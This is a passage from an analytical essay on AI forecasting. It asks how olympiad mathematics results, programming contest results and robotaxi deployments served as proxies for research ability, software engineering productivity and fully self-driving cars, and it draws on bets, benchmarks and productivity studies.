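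Investors went further and extrapolated the trend. ARK Invest's *AI Is Accelerating Faster Than Forecasters Anticipated* (2024) charted the expected wait on the general question, which had shrunk from 80 years before GPT-3 to eight years by January 2024. It extended the trend in two ways, one assuming the forecast was now "well-tuned" and a faster one assuming "forecaster error" would continue. The faster one had some basis, because forecasters who know which way their estimate will move next should move it now, so a long run of revisions in one direction suggests they are updating too slowly. But by spring 2026 the trend had stopped. The eight-year wait had pointed to early 2032, and the median was now August 2032.

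More recently, even the direction of the trend has been misleading, because it suggested that AI progress was disappointing. According to 80,000 Hours, the general question's median rose by two years, to 2033, in the year to February 2026. Yet by the end of 2025, AI had scored 40% on the FrontierMath benchmark, above the 32% that Todd, who was more optimistic than most forecasters, had predicted for the end of 2026.

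As with the weak question, a year passing without a resolution could account for much of that rise. The early 2025 forecasts that Longterm Wiki summarises had a median of mid-2030, with a quarter of the probability before some point in 2026 and a quarter after 2039. If forecasters had put 15% on the year that then passed, the same calculation puts the new median at the old 57.5% mark. If the probability between mid-2030 and 2039 was spread evenly, that mark falls in early 2033, which matches the actual median. Forecasters probably put more weight on the earlier years of that range, so the real effect would be somewhat smaller. Even so, a small move to a later date is weak evidence that they have become more pessimistic.

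## Olympiad mathematics as a sign of research ability

Mathematics is a rare case where both a popular proxy and something close to the outcome it stands for have occurred. In July 2025 AI systems reached a gold-medal score at the International Mathematical Olympiad, which forecasters had been betting on for years. In November 2026 a mathematician working with an AI proved the Riemann hypothesis, until then probably the most famous open problem in the subject. We can now ask how well the medal indicated research ability.

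### How the medal works

Each country sends up to six school students, who get three problems a day for two days and have four and a half hours each day to solve them. Every answer has to be a proof, which expert graders score from 0 to 7 points, so a perfect total is 42. A student who finds the right number without proving it gets at most 1 point for that problem.

The score needed for gold varies from year to year because the organisers set the cutoffs so that roughly 8% of contestants get gold, the next 16% silver and the next 24% bronze. According to Epoch AI, full marks on four problems were enough for gold in three of the ten years before 2025, and five were needed in the other seven. The gold cutoff was 35 points in 2025 and 29 in 2026.

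Epoch called medals "a fickle metric" for AI. The score needed for a medal depends only on how the students do, and people and machines struggle with different problems. If a year's problems happen to be hard for teenagers and easy for computers, a weaker AI can win gold.

Among people, olympiad success correlates with research success. At least a third of the winners of the Fields Medal, roughly the Nobel Prize of mathematics, won olympiad medals when they were young. But as with the SAT, a machine that matches the medalists' scores might lack their other abilities, such as the ability to work on one question for years.

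### What the forecasts were meant to settle

In late 2021, Paul Christiano and Eliezer Yudkowsky were arguing about how AI progress would unfold. Christiano expected it to be fairly gradual and predictable, while Yudkowsky thought sudden jumps were more likely. They had a hard time finding an event to which their views gave different probabilities. Yudkowsky named several that looked likelier on Christiano's view than on his own, such as the world economy doubling within four years, or someone spending $10 trillion to train one AI model, but neither of these would settle the argument soon. Although neither man was especially interested in school contests, they did disagree about whether an AI would win Olympiad gold by 2025. Christiano put the probability under 8% and Yudkowsky put it over 16%.

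In *IMO challenge bet with Eliezer*, Christiano wrote down in advance how much the result would change his mind, which forecasters rarely do. A gold medal might raise his probability of transformative AI by 2040 from 25% to about 40%. That would double the odds from 1:3 to 2:3. The implied likelihood ratio is 2, meaning he considered the medal twice as probable in futures with transformative AI by 2040 as in futures without it.

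Together, the ratio and his 8% forecast imply that the medal has a 12.8% chance in the futures with transformative AI and a 6.4% chance in the rest, since 0.25 × 0.128 + 0.75 × 0.064 = 0.08. If no AI won gold, his 25% should have dropped only to about 23.7%. Christiano was giving rough numbers, so the decimals mean little, but a medal would still have been significant news, whereas its absence should barely have changed his forecast.

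He also said that gold would raise his probability of a "hard takeoff" from 30% to 50%, a likelihood ratio of about 2.3. In a hard takeoff, AI goes very quickly from about human level to far beyond it.

The "1 bit of epistemic credit" that Christiano promised Yudkowsky for a win compares two forecasters, not two futures. Yudkowsky gave the medal twice the probability that Christiano did, and a factor of two is one bit. Without a medal, Christiano would have earned about an eighth of a bit, because he gave that outcome 92% and Yudkowsky gave it 84%, a factor of 1.095.

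Taken literally, the bit means that someone who had trusted the two men equally should trust Yudkowsky twice as much after a medal. Christiano originally wrote this in the post, but moved it to a footnote after a reader objected that neither man seemed to have put much effort into the question. That reader would have raised Yudkowsky's weight by about 5%. The bit also applies only to these two men. Another reader gave the medal a 30% chance on a hunch that it would be easier than most people thought, which would have earned 1.9 bits against Christiano.

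Christiano acknowledged that the medal was a weak test of the original argument. Little money had gone into automated theorem proving, so a jump there wouldn't show that progress is jumpy in fields where everyone is competing. There was also almost no trend to extrapolate. After the 2025 contest, a reader commented under the post that they had lost track of which views had produced the disagreement.

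### Gold without the hard problems

Christiano gave a 4% chance that an AI would solve the hardest problem at any olympiad from 2022 to 2025. His probability for gold had to be higher because an AI might win gold by solving easier problems.

At first he thought gold by 2025 was out of reach. He raised his estimate within a week, after looking at old problems and medal cutoffs, without learning anything new about AI. Problems 1 and 4 are often close to routine, and a program can solve most olympiad geometry problems using algebra.

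A reader who had served on the jury of a similar contest, the Romanian Master of Mathematics, gave the 2015 Olympiad as an extreme example. Two of its problems were geometry that a program could solve by brute-force calculation, one was easy combinatorics, and two were types of equation that suit specialised solvers. A system built for the purpose might have scored 35 points that year without being anywhere near able to solve problem 6. In the notation of the first section, P(Q|not C) was higher than the medal's reputation suggested.

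Picking the "hardest" problem was awkward too. Christiano's rule was to use problem 6, but to switch to problem 3 if problem 6 was geometry, or if problem 6 was algebra and problem 3 was combinatorics. Someone pointed out that this rule could still select a problem that is trivial for a machine, such as problem 3 from 2005, which a program with the right algebra tool could solve easily.

In 2024 problem 6 was algebra and problem 3 was combinatorics, so Christiano's rule selects problem 3. Google's AlphaProof, which writes proofs in a formal language called Lean, failed that problem but solved problem 6, which almost no student managed. Together with a geometry program it solved four of the six problems, enough for silver, though it took days. Epoch AI looked at the proof of problem 6 and found it uninteresting. A person would work out general properties of the function in the question, whereas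 AlphaProof applied the given condition repeatedly in a long case-by-case analysis. None of the seven solutions in the organisers' guide for graders looks like AlphaProof's.

Christiano later posted detailed settlement rules on Manifold, which set a time limit, banned partial credit and closed most of the other loopholes a company might use to claim a medal. For example, people could translate the problems into a formal language, but the translation couldn't include the answer. A system that wrote in ordinary language could draft many proofs, but had to choose one to submit. The rules didn't specify which problems a system had to solve, and Christiano estimated that one limited to the opening problems, geometry and a few standard kinds of algebra and number theory could solve enough problems for gold in 10–20% of years.

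### Five problems out of six

At the International Mathematical Olympiad in July 2025, AI systems from Google DeepMind and OpenAI each solved problems 1 to 5 and failed problem 6. *Google and OpenAI get 2025 IMO gold* notes that their scores of 35 points were exactly the threshold for gold. Dawn (2025) quotes the olympiad's president, Gregor Dolinar, as saying that the graders found Google's proofs "clear, precise and most of them easy to follow". Willison adds that only six of the 630 students got full marks on problem 6.

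Christiano confirmed that an AI had won gold, so the 8% event had happened. The 4% event apparently had not, since problem 6 was combinatorics and therefore counted as the hardest. In 2022 he had written that gold in only some of the years, without the hardest problems, would move him in the same direction but by less. Anyone who moved all the way from 25% to 40% in July 2025 therefore updated too much by Christiano's own standard.

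Epoch AI's *We didn’t learn much from the IMO* (2025) went through the problems one at a time. It used difficulty ratings from Evan Chen, a coach of the US team, where 5 is easy for an olympiad and 50 is "brutal".

| Problem | Subject | Rating | How the AI systems did |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Combinatorics and geometry | 5 | Solved, with a lot of algebra |
| 2 | Geometry | 20 | Solved by grinding |
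| 3 | Number theory | 25 | Solved the way people do |
| 4 | Number theory | 15 | Solved the way people do |
| 5 | Algebra | 15 | Solved the way people do |
| 6 | Combinatorics | 50 | Did not find the right answer |

AI systems had already solved harder problems than these five. The one AlphaProof solved in 2024 was rated 40, and in May 2025 Google announced that its Deep Think model had solved a US national olympiad problem rated 30. No problem on the 2025 paper was rated between 25 and 50, so the contest couldn't show whether the new models had improved in the range where improvement would have been newsworthy. Epoch attributed this to bad luck. Only one other olympiad since 2000 had five problems rated 25 or below.

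The problem people found easiest was perhaps the most revealing. It asks about straight lines that cover a triangular grid of points. A person notices that in any large enough triangle, one of the lines must run along a side. Removing that line leaves the same puzzle in a smaller triangle, so solving the smallest case is enough. Chen's solution makes this step in a sentence, while the AI systems needed paragraphs of algebra, apparently because they couldn't picture the smaller triangle.

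Epoch's own forecast ran into the difficulty Christiano had worried about. Before the contest, Epoch gave a 5% chance that a language model would either produce a creative solution or solve problem 3 or 6, which are normally the hardest of each day. Two language models then solved problem 3, but it was unusually easy that year, and trying some prime numbers in the given condition was enough to solve it. The event Epoch had given a 5% chance therefore happened without the creativity Epoch was looking for.

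Epoch considered reliability the real achievement. Each system submitted one answer per problem and made no logical errors in five proofs. A system that writes a flawless proof of each problem 80% of the time would get all five right in only 33% of attempts. To do so 90% of the time, it would need a success rate of about 98% on each problem. *MathArena* (2025), which tests models on new competition problems as soon as they appear, found that the best public models at the time scored just under 40% on the same exam. The top scorer, Gemini 2.5 Pro, solved problem 3 in one of its four attempts and got much of the credit on problems 4 and 5, so it seems to have had many of the right ideas and lost marks in the details.

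Epoch is right that the medal revealed little new ability at *solving* problems, but reliability is easy to undervalue. Errors compound over a long proof. If a proof has 200 steps, raising the reliability of each step from 99% to 99.9% raises the chance that the whole proof is correct from 13% to 82%. A model that can tell a valid argument from an almost valid one in ordinary prose, where no program can check it, has an ability that research badly needs.

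The generality of the systems also mattered. Both winners were language models, and OpenAI said it had not optimised its model for olympiad questions, though according to Willison this wasn't true of Google's. Christiano had mainly worried that a traditional theorem prover would narrowly win gold in an easy year, and Epoch had given AlphaProof a 70% chance of gold. A medal won that way would have been much weaker evidence about AI in general.

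### Full marks

A year later, AI models solved the hardest problems too. Chen (2026), in *RedNote’s AI model is first to achieve flawless score at maths Olympiad*, reported that a model from the Chinese social media company RedNote, the lightest of the three in its family, had scored 42 out of 42. According to The Standard's *AI catches up with humans to score 100 at top maths contest*, Huawei announced a perfect score for its system the same week. RedNote said that companies received the problems only after the students had sat the exam, and that it submitted its answers to the organisers for grading. Seven of the 666 students also got full marks.

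Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5 gives the most detailed account of a perfect score. The model took the exam without tools and wrote four separate solutions to each problem, and a panel of three AI models accepted all 24. Human experts then marked one solution per problem, specified in advance by Anthropic, and gave each full marks. The model's knowledge cutoff was in May, two months before the contest, so it can't have memorised the answers. The investor Deedy Das also tested four leading models on the problems and reported 42 points for each.

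Getting 24 out of 24 is much better evidence than a single perfect paper, because it leaves little room for luck. The gold cutoff fell from 35 points to 29 in 2026, which suggests that strong students found the problems harder than the year before.

The olympiad is now saturated, so it can't tell forecasters anything about further progress.

### From contest problems to open ones

When the 2025 medals came out, the Toronto mathematician Daniel Litt warned against reading too much into them. In a passage that Willison (2025) quotes, Litt says that good research takes months or years. He thought that AI lacked many of the abilities needed for both research and other jobs, such as long-term planning and consistency, and that research offered little training data and no clear reward to train on. But he allowed that some of these obstacles might disappear soon.

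The first careful test of the gap came in June 2026. For the First Proof project, ten mathematicians each contributed a question they had solved in their own research but not yet published, so no model could have had access to the answer. Four AI systems worked on the questions without human help, and 30 mathematicians vetted the results. *Humans outperform AI at this highly rigorous mathematics test* (Castelvecchi, 2026) reports that the best system solved six of the ten. That system, from a team at ETH Zurich, used ChatGPT to draft answers and three chatbots to criticise and improve them. All four systems failed on three of the questions.

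The ETH team said that on some of the unsolved questions the systems had most of the argument but lacked one unexpected idea, and on others they had the right plan but couldn't carry out all the details. Lauren Williams, a Harvard mathematician who helps run First Proof, thought the unsolved questions were further from anything in the published literature, though not necessarily harder. That fits the 2025 olympiad, where the systems did well whenever the obvious approach worked.

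Six out of ten was probably below what the best AI could do at the time. First Proof admitted only publicly available models, which excluded Google's specialised mathematics system and the full version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos. OpenAI was the only large company to take part. A month earlier, an OpenAI chatbot had solved an 80-year-old problem set by the mathematician Paul Erdős.

In September, OpenAI released a solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, which concerns the equations of fluid flow. It released hundreds of AI-generated results at once on 6 October, the date given in Brandenberger, Mularczyk and Woodruff's survey of early-career mathematicians. Williams (2026) reports in *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem* that Levent Alpöge of Anthropic and Tristan Buckmaster of New York University announced a stronger solution to Navier–Stokes on 20 November.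 The same day, Alpöge announced that he and Claude had proved the Riemann hypothesis.

Bernhard Riemann proposed the hypothesis in 1859, after finding that the irregular pattern of the prime numbers is closely tied to what is now called the zeta function. The hypothesis concerns where that function equals zero. Mathematicians had tried to prove it for more than 160 years, and it carried a $1 million prize (Yates, 2026, *AI may have helped solve the most famous problem in maths*).

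Alpöge published the proof as 17 million lines of Lean, probably more than people had ever written in the language. Lean checks that every step follows from the definitions and earlier steps. The day after the announcement, a group of independent mathematicians reported that several proof-checkers had accepted the whole proof.

Two weeks later an internal OpenAI model disproved the smooth four-dimensional Poincaré conjecture, a major open question in topology. GeekRadar reported in December that the model had constructed spaces that match the ordinary four-dimensional sphere continuously but not smoothly, and that Lean had verified the main result.

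### A poor indicator or an early one?

The medal now looks like an early sign of research ability, since the Riemann proof came only sixteen months after the first gold. Anyone who concluded in July 2025 that AI would soon do serious mathematics was right, and the proof would have surprised people who had dismissed the medal as school mathematics.

This doesn't refute Epoch's claim that we learned little from the contest, because how much people learn from a result depends on what they already knew. In 2022 Christiano gave gold an 8% chance, so it would have been informative to him then. By July 2025 AI had already won silver and solved a hard problem from the US olympiad, and Epoch thought some system would probably win gold. Forecasters should therefore have made most of their update in stages before the contest instead of waiting for the medal.

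The kind of AI involved, as well as the timing, is a reason to connect the medal with the research. General-purpose language models won the golds, and models of the same broad kind went on to solve the Erdős problem, most of the First Proof questions and the Riemann hypothesis. In 2024 it still looked as if a specialised prover and a geometry program might win gold first, and they could have done so without any of these research results following.

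Still, this is one history, and we can't learn from it how often a gold medal would be followed by research results if AI had developed differently. The companies also put a lot of effort into mathematics during those sixteen months, perhaps partly because of the medals. It would be risky to assume that success in another field's student competition will lead to research in that field as quickly, because few sciences have anything comparable to a program that can check a formal proof within days.

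### Choosing problems and explaining answers

Students know that an olympiad problem has a solution, that it uses school-level tools, and that a good contestant can find it in an afternoon, which is a large hint. First Proof removed some of that hint, though somebody had already found proofs for all its questions. Nobody knew whether the Riemann hypothesis was true, so it came with no assurance that a proof existed. AI can therefore now solve a posed problem without being told that a solution exists, which the olympiad medal could not have shown.

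The headline results provide almost no evidence about whether AI can choose good problems, an ability that mathematicians prize. The Erdős problem, Navier–Stokes, the Riemann hypothesis and the four-dimensional Poincaré conjecture were all questions that people had asked decades or centuries earlier. This is weak evidence that AI can't choose good problems, because the answer to a famous question makes headlines immediately, while a good new question may take years to be recognised as one. The division of labour on the Riemann proof is also hard to judge from outside, since Alpöge is himself a mathematician and described the work as done with Claude. Four days after the announcement, Quanta Magazine's *Transformation*, a weekly column on mathematics and AI, carried an article on what authorship now means.

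Graders in 2025 found Google's olympiad proofs easy to follow. Mathematicians now know that the Riemann hypothesis is true, but they have no readable proof that explains why. Romero (2026), in *AI Just Cracked the Hardest Problem in Mathematics. It Will Change Everything*, reports that Alpöge's attempt to produce one passed 250,000 pages, and that Alpöge called it an "unreadable travesty of slop".

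Many mathematicians would say the point was to learn why the Riemann hypothesis is true, since a good proof usually contains ideas that help with other problems. Discussing AlphaProof's 2024 solution, Epoch guessed that most mathematicians would see such grinding as a dead end for interesting questions. We can't yet tell whether the Riemann proof is a vast grind or contains new ideas that are hard to find. Either way, a proof that nobody can read has settled one of the most interesting questions in mathematics, so unreadability is no longer a good reason to expect AI to get stuck.

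The First Proof answers had a smaller fault of the same kind. Several systems solved one question by adapting an earlier paper, in places copying its phrases and notation line by line. They never cited it, so readers couldn't tell from the answers where the method came from.

A forecaster who cares about research ability should therefore ask separately about proving, explaining and choosing questions. Lean has made questions like "Will an AI prove this conjecture?" easy to settle. "Will a mathematician be able to teach the proof in a graduate course?" is harder to judge but closer to what people usually mean by understanding. It is harder still to judge whether mathematicians will spend years on a question that an AI thought of, and olympiad scores have no obvious bearing on that.

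## Programming contests as a sign of software engineering ability

Programming contests resemble software engineering less closely than math olympiads resemble the work of mathematicians, which also ends in a proof. By 2026 AI systems were beating the best human competitive programmers, while researchers still disagreed about how much AI helped working programmers.

Saying that an AI "can program" may mean any of three things, and contests test only the first. The first is writing correct code, meaning a program that does what its description requires. The second is making maintainable changes to a large existing program, which the people responsible for it would accept and could still work with years later. The third is increasing useful output, so that users end up with more or better software.

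### What a contest problem supplies

*Competition-Level Code Generation with AlphaCode* (Li, Choi and colleagues, 2022) gives an example of a contest problem of medium difficulty. Someone typing a string of letters may press Backspace instead of any letter, which deletes the last letter still on the screen. The program must decide whether typing one given string this way can produce another. For example, "ababa" can become "ba" but not "bb".

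The solution works backwards from the ends of both strings. If the last letters match, it keeps them and moves on. If they don't, the typist must have pressed Backspace there, which removes that letter and the one before it. AlphaCode, DeepMind's contest program, solved this problem in about 25 lines.

The problem statement gives the input format, the maximum string length, the required output and worked examples. A server then runs each submission on hidden tests, with a two-second time limit in this case, and reports whether it passed.

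Software engineers rarely get the precise problem statements and automatic grading that contestants do. A customer might complain that some invoices are wrong, and an engineer has to work out what "wrong" means, find the cause somewhere in millions of lines of code, and fix it without breaking anything else, with no automatic grader to confirm that the job is finished.

### From mid-table to first place

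AlphaCode generated a huge number of candidate programs for each problem, discarded those that failed the worked examples, grouped the rest by behaviour, and submitted at most ten. In ten simulated contests on the website Codeforces, it finished on average in the top 54.3%, slightly below the middle of the field.

Progress sped up once developers trained language models to reason at length before answering. OpenAI's *Competitive Programming with Large Reasoning Models* (2025) reports Codeforces ratings, which work much like chess ratings. GPT-4o was rated 808 (11th percentile). Its successor o1 reached 1673 (89th percentile), and o3 reached 2724 (99.8th percentile).

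OpenAI also built a version of o1 for the 2024 International Olympiad in Informatics (IOI), the main contest for school students. It used a method designed by people to choose which programs to submit, and scored 213 points out of 600. OpenAI later ran o3, a more capable general model, on the same problems without that method. It scored 395.64, so the contest-specific engineering was no longer necessary to pass the gold threshold of about 360.

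| Contest | AI system | AI result | Human comparison |
|---|---|---|---|
| Codeforces, reported 2022 | AlphaCode | Top 54.3% on average | Over 5,000 entrants per contest |
| IOI 2024 | OpenAI, specially trained | 213 of 600 points | Gold from about 360 |
| IOI 2025 | OpenAI, general models | Sixth place | 330 contestants |
| ICPC World Finals 2025 | OpenAI, general models | 12 of 12 problems | Best team solved 11 |
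| ICPC World Finals 2025 | Google, Gemini 2.5 Deep Think | 10 of 12 problems | Best team solved 11 |
| AtCoder World Tour Finals 2026 | OpenAI | 8,300 points | Best human 4,300 |
| IOI 2026 | Nvidia, specially trained | 535.4 of 600 points | Best human 498.27 |

The International Collegiate Programming Contest (ICPC) gives teams of three university students five hours and one shared computer. At the 2025 finals, OpenAI's models solved 11 of the 12 problems on their first submission and the hardest on their ninth. Willison quotes an OpenAI researcher who said the models could run code but had no internet access. Google's system solved a problem that no human team solved. Lin and Cheng (2025) note in *Gemini achieves gold-medal level at the International Collegiate Programming Contest World Finals* that the organisers confirmed the system's solutions but did not check the system itself.

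The 2026 AtCoder finals, an event in Japan for elite programmers, were harder. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI's AI beats every human at AtCoder, a top competitive programming contest*, OpenAI's system took hours to solve two of the five problems. No human solved more than three. An OpenAI researcher said the company's system couldn't have solved most of the problems six months earlier.

Nvidia's IOI score calls for more caution because the organisers did not supervise the system and Nvidia had built it specifically for this contest. *Post-Training Language Models for Gold-Medal Performance in Coding Competitions* (Ficek, Narenthiran and colleagues, 2026) reports that the system ran during the contest, within the students' limits on time, internet access and submissions.

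Tests on the previous year's problems show how much a system can gain from instant marking. Nvidia's larger general model scored 304 points when it wrote one program per problem. Its score rose to 502 when it wrote up to 200 programs for a problem, submitted ten, looked at which parts had earned points and tried again, for up to five rounds. Programmers at work can also run tests, but there is no complete set of hidden tests for a feature that hasn't been built yet.

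ICPCNews first announced the 2026 ICPC finals for November 2026, but ICPC now lists them for April 2027. A forecasting question on whether an AI would outscore every team at those finals by the end of 2026 could not resolve Yes, however good the systems were.

### Passing tests and getting a change accepted

OpenAI's reasoning models also improved at more realistic programming, though unevenly. Between the preview of o1 and the full version, the Codeforces result rose from the 62nd percentile to the 89th, while the success rate on HackerRank Astra, a set of 65 project-style tasks, rose by only three percentage points. From o1 to o3, the score on SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 real problems from open-source projects, rose by 22.8 points. Contest results were therefore some guide to other programming ability. But all of these benchmarks are scored automatically, so they don't measure whether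 anyone would want to keep the code.

METR tested AI on real work in a randomised trial, *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (2025). Sixteen developers listed 246 tasks they needed to do on large open-source projects they knew well, and METR randomly allowed or prohibited AI for each task. The developers took 19% longer when they could use AI. They had expected AI to cut their time by 24%, and afterwards they still believed it had cut their time by 20%.

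The trial ran from February to June 2025, and OpenAI published o3's 99.8th-percentile rating that February. The developers mostly used Anthropic's Claude models rather than o3, so this isn't a test of one model in both settings. Still, a prediction from the contest results that AI would soon make expert programmers much faster would have been wrong for these sixteen developers, at least at the time.

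METR then examined one reason for the gap in *Algorithmic vs. Holistic Evaluation* (2025), giving 18 tasks from the trial's projects to an agent running Claude 3.7 Sonnet. The agent's code passed the projects' own tests 38% of the time, but METR's staff read the passing code and found none of it ready to merge into the shared program. The code often lacked documentation or tests of its own, or was hard to read. METR estimated that fixing a typical passing attempt would take 20 to 30 minutes, about a third of the time an experienced developer would need for the whole task.

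That result comes from a small sample and an old model. In *Many SWE-bench-Passing PRs Would Not Be Merged into Main* (2026), METR asked maintainers of some SWE-bench projects to judge changes by a range of newer agents. The maintainers would have rejected roughly half of the changes that had passed the automatic tests. The agents had no chance to respond to criticism, as a human colleague would, so this understates what they could deliver with a reviewer's help. Even so, passing the tests was weak evidence that a change was acceptable.

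METR (2026) began a larger version of the productivity trial in August 2025, but more and more developers refused to take part because they did not want to work without AI. Those who gained most from AI were presumably the most likely to refuse, so the results from those who remained would understate how useful AI was. METR concluded that the results were unreliable.

People reported METR's estimates of how AI affected developers' speed even though the evidence was weak. *METR's developer productivity research* (2026) criticises posts that announced an 18% productivity boost, while *Vibe Coding* (2026), a review of the research, describes the estimate for the original developers as essentially unchanged from the earlier slowdown. Both accounts probably come from the same number. METR estimated that the returning developers' completion times had changed by −18%, a speedup that is easy to misread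 as another slowdown, and the margin of error included no effect. *An update from the study that said devs were actually slower* quotes METR's view that AI probably helped developers more in early 2026 than a year before, but that the trial was "only very weak evidence" of how much more.

### A company that doubled its code changes

The best evidence on what happened next comes from a single software company. In June 2025 its chief technology officer told the engineers to double their output within a year, measured by merged pull requests. A pull request is a proposed change to a shared program, which colleagues normally review before it is merged. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) followed 802 developers and 196,212 pull requests from January 2024 to April 2026.

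The company reached its target in the tenth month. Pull requests per active developer rose from 21.2 a month in early 2025 to 44.3 in April 2026, by which time AI had written about 90% of them. Not all of the increase can be credited to AI, because other things at the company changed over the same period. The researchers therefore compared the change in each developer's output after they started using AI with the change over the same months among colleagues whose AI use stayed the same. Their main estimate is that AI raised output by 46%. Two stricter methods put the average gain at only about 14% and 18%, and neither result was statistically significant at the 5% level. The researchers think those methods understate a gain that grows with use, which is plausible, but AI's share of the doubling remains uncertain.

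Developers don't seem to have split their work into smaller pieces, even though a target like this encourages it. The median pull request grew from 35 lines to 61, and the number of new features per developer rose along with the number of bug fixes. Longer hours explained at most a fifth of the gain.

Starting to use AI raised output by 44% in repositories (collections of code) created since 2022, but by only 12% in older ones, and the smaller increase could have been chance. This is consistent with the slowdown METR found, since the developers in its trial worked on mature projects. Contest programs are at the other extreme, because they are written from scratch and nobody has to maintain them.

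The company's pull requests grew 3.1 times while its pool of reviewers grew only 1.5 times, and the reviewers couldn't keep up. The share of pull requests that at least one person reviewed fell from 89% to 68%, and the share with a written human comment fell from 39% to 21%. Because the total also grew, the number that no human reviewed rose roughly ninefold. AI reviewers covered much of the difference, checking 84% of pull requests by the end.

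This apparently did the company no harm. Developers did not later reverse a larger share of changes, and the rate of follow-up fixes did not rise. But these measures reflect only mistakes that somebody notices quickly, and the study by He and colleagues had no data on outages or on how hard the new code would be to maintain.

Results were worse in a larger data set that did include such problems. *Vibe Coding* reports figures on 22,000 developers from Faros AI, which sells software for measuring engineering teams. By May 2026 individual developers were still producing more, but review time, bugs per developer and incidents per pull request had all grown several times faster than output. The figures don't come from a randomised comparison, and Faros has a commercial interest in showing that teams need better measurement. Still, they are a good reason not to assume that the stable reversal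 rate at the company discussed earlier is typical.

Open-source AI projects show a milder version of the same change. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) analysed code review at 224 organisations. People reviewed about 80% of pull requests without signs of AI use. The rate for AI-written pull requests was typically about eight percentage points lower, but this gap disappeared when the analysis weighted the results by contributor, so a few prolific people may account for it. Among "fleet operators", apparently people who run many coding agents at once, the review rate fell from about 50% in early 2024 to below 30%.

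He and colleagues studied an unusually favourable case, a company that put no limit on spending for AI tools. The cost of its main tool rose from $42 to $856 per developer per month. They treat the gain as an upper bound on what other companies should have expected in that period.

### More code, but not as much more software

Even a maintainable code change may not be useful to anyone. MIT Sloan's *AI boosts worker productivity — but does that translate to final outputs?* (2026) describes research by Demirer, Musolff and Yang, who found that AI raised coding activity by as much as 180% but software releases by only 30%, and that downloads did not rise to match.

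A large gain in coding speed can easily become a modest gain in releases, which could explain how the first two numbers fit together. Suppose writing code took 36% of the work behind a release, and the rest went to deciding what to build, reviewing, testing and coordinating with other teams. If AI makes the writing 2.8 times as fast and changes nothing else, the total time falls to 0.64 + 0.36/2.8, or about 77% of what it was. The same people can then produce about 30% more releases. Even if writing code took no time, they could produce only 56% more. The 36% is an invented figure, chosen to make the two numbers fit, and the real causes may be different.

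Faster releases would not fix the problem with downloads, because people have limited time and a limited number of problems that software can solve. A programmer who publishes twice as many apps shouldn't expect twice as many users. The extra code may still be useful even if downloads stay flat, since download counts miss some useful software, such as a script that saves one office an hour a week. But flat downloads do suggest that the shortage of programmers was not the only thing limiting useful software.

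### What the contests predicted

Contest results were a good early sign that AI would write correct code on a much larger scale. In the MirrorCode benchmark, a model rebuilds a program without seeing its source code. Clark reports that at least one model run matched the original perfectly on 17 of the 25 programs. One of these, a configuration language made by Apple, has 61,000 lines of code. The leading models of a year earlier would have scored about 30% and managed only simpler programs, such as a calendar tool. Epoch AI and METR first announced MirrorCode in April 2026, seven months after the ICPC finals.

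AI agents now often finish software tasks that would take a skilled person a day or more, which answers the objection that contest programs are short. But MirrorCode, in which an AI copies an existing program, keeps the other two advantages of a contest, because the original program is a complete specification and a computer can check the copy against it. The score doesn't depend on whether users want the program or whether anyone can maintain the copy.

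For maintainable changes, the delay was longer and is harder to measure. About fourteen months passed between OpenAI's report of o3's rating and the month when the company's developers had doubled their output. Some of that time went into making better models and some into learning how to use them, since developers gained more the more they had used them. He et al. tried to separate the two and couldn't. When they tested a made-up model release in August 2025, it appeared to have as large an effect as the real ones.

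AI now writes most of the code at the leading AI laboratories, so a forecaster who dismissed the contests as mere puzzles would also have been badly wrong. These laboratories are probably the best case for AI coding, because their staff know the tools well and can check much of what they build by running experiments. An old bank with decades of undocumented code has neither advantage.

Contest results have so far provided little evidence about useful output. Forecasting questions about output should avoid counting pull requests or lines of code, which AI can easily multiply. The number of releases is a somewhat better measure, though a company can inflate it by publishing smaller updates. Questions about how many people still use a product after a year, or how much they pay for it, would take longer to resolve but come much closer to what most people mean by better software.

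## Self-driving cars: limited service areas and driving anywhere

Driverless taxis should be a much better proxy than programming contests, which only resemble a programmer's job, because the taxis do actual driving on public roads with paying passengers. But the company that runs the taxis chooses the roads. By December 2026, Waymo, a subsidiary of Google's parent company, was carrying passengers in about 15 US cities with nobody in the driver's seat, while no company appeared to sell a car that could drive itself wherever its owner wanted to go. A forecast that "self-driving cars" would arrive by 2026 could be right or wrong depending on whether it meant taxis in limited areas or cars that can drive anywhere.

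### Level 4 and Level 5

Most forecasts about self-driving cars refer to the levels of driving automation in SAE International's *J3016* (2021), a standard from an association of vehicle engineers. At Level 0, a person does all the driving. At Levels 1 and 2, the car controls its speed, its steering or both, but a person has to watch the road constantly. At Level 3, the system does all the driving under certain conditions, but a person must be ready to take over when alerted. At Level 4, nobody has to be ready, because the system can bring the car to a safe stop if something goes wrong.

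A Level 4 system has to do this only within its operational design domain, the conditions its designers built it for. These can include particular streets, types of road, speeds, weather and times of day. A Level 5 system has no such limits and must be able to drive anywhere in its region of the world that a typically skilled person could reasonably drive. It may still pull over for a flood or a white-out snowstorm, as a human driver would have to.

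Level 4 therefore covers a very wide range of systems. It includes driverless airport shuttles on closed tracks, which SAE International points out have existed for decades. In 2015, someone who was asked when Level 4 would arrive could have replied that it already had. The levels also don't rank systems by how advanced their technology is. A Level 3 system that handles open roads in bad weather may need much better technology than a Level 4 shuttle.

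The levels are also hard to use for settling bets. According to SAE International, no set of tests can establish a system's level. The manufacturer assigns it based on what it designed the system to do, so even Metaculus' imaginary clairvoyant, who could watch every journey a car made, would have to ask the manufacturer what it intended. A Level 5 system doesn't drop to Level 4 just because it meets a road it can't handle.

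Even at Levels 4 and 5, people may help a car remotely. In remote assistance, a person advises a car that has encountered something it can't handle, for instance by looking through its cameras and confirming that the object in the lane is an empty bag. If the person steers or brakes, that is remote driving, which doesn't count as automation.

### How one milestone became several

In about 2010, the writers Tim Lee and Ryan Avent argued over whether Avent's infant daughter would ever need to learn to drive. National Review reported that Avent expected self-driving cars to be ready before she turned 16 in 2026, while Lee doubted that consumers would get them before the 2030s. They bet on whether the cars would be widely available to people without driving licences by her 16th birthday.

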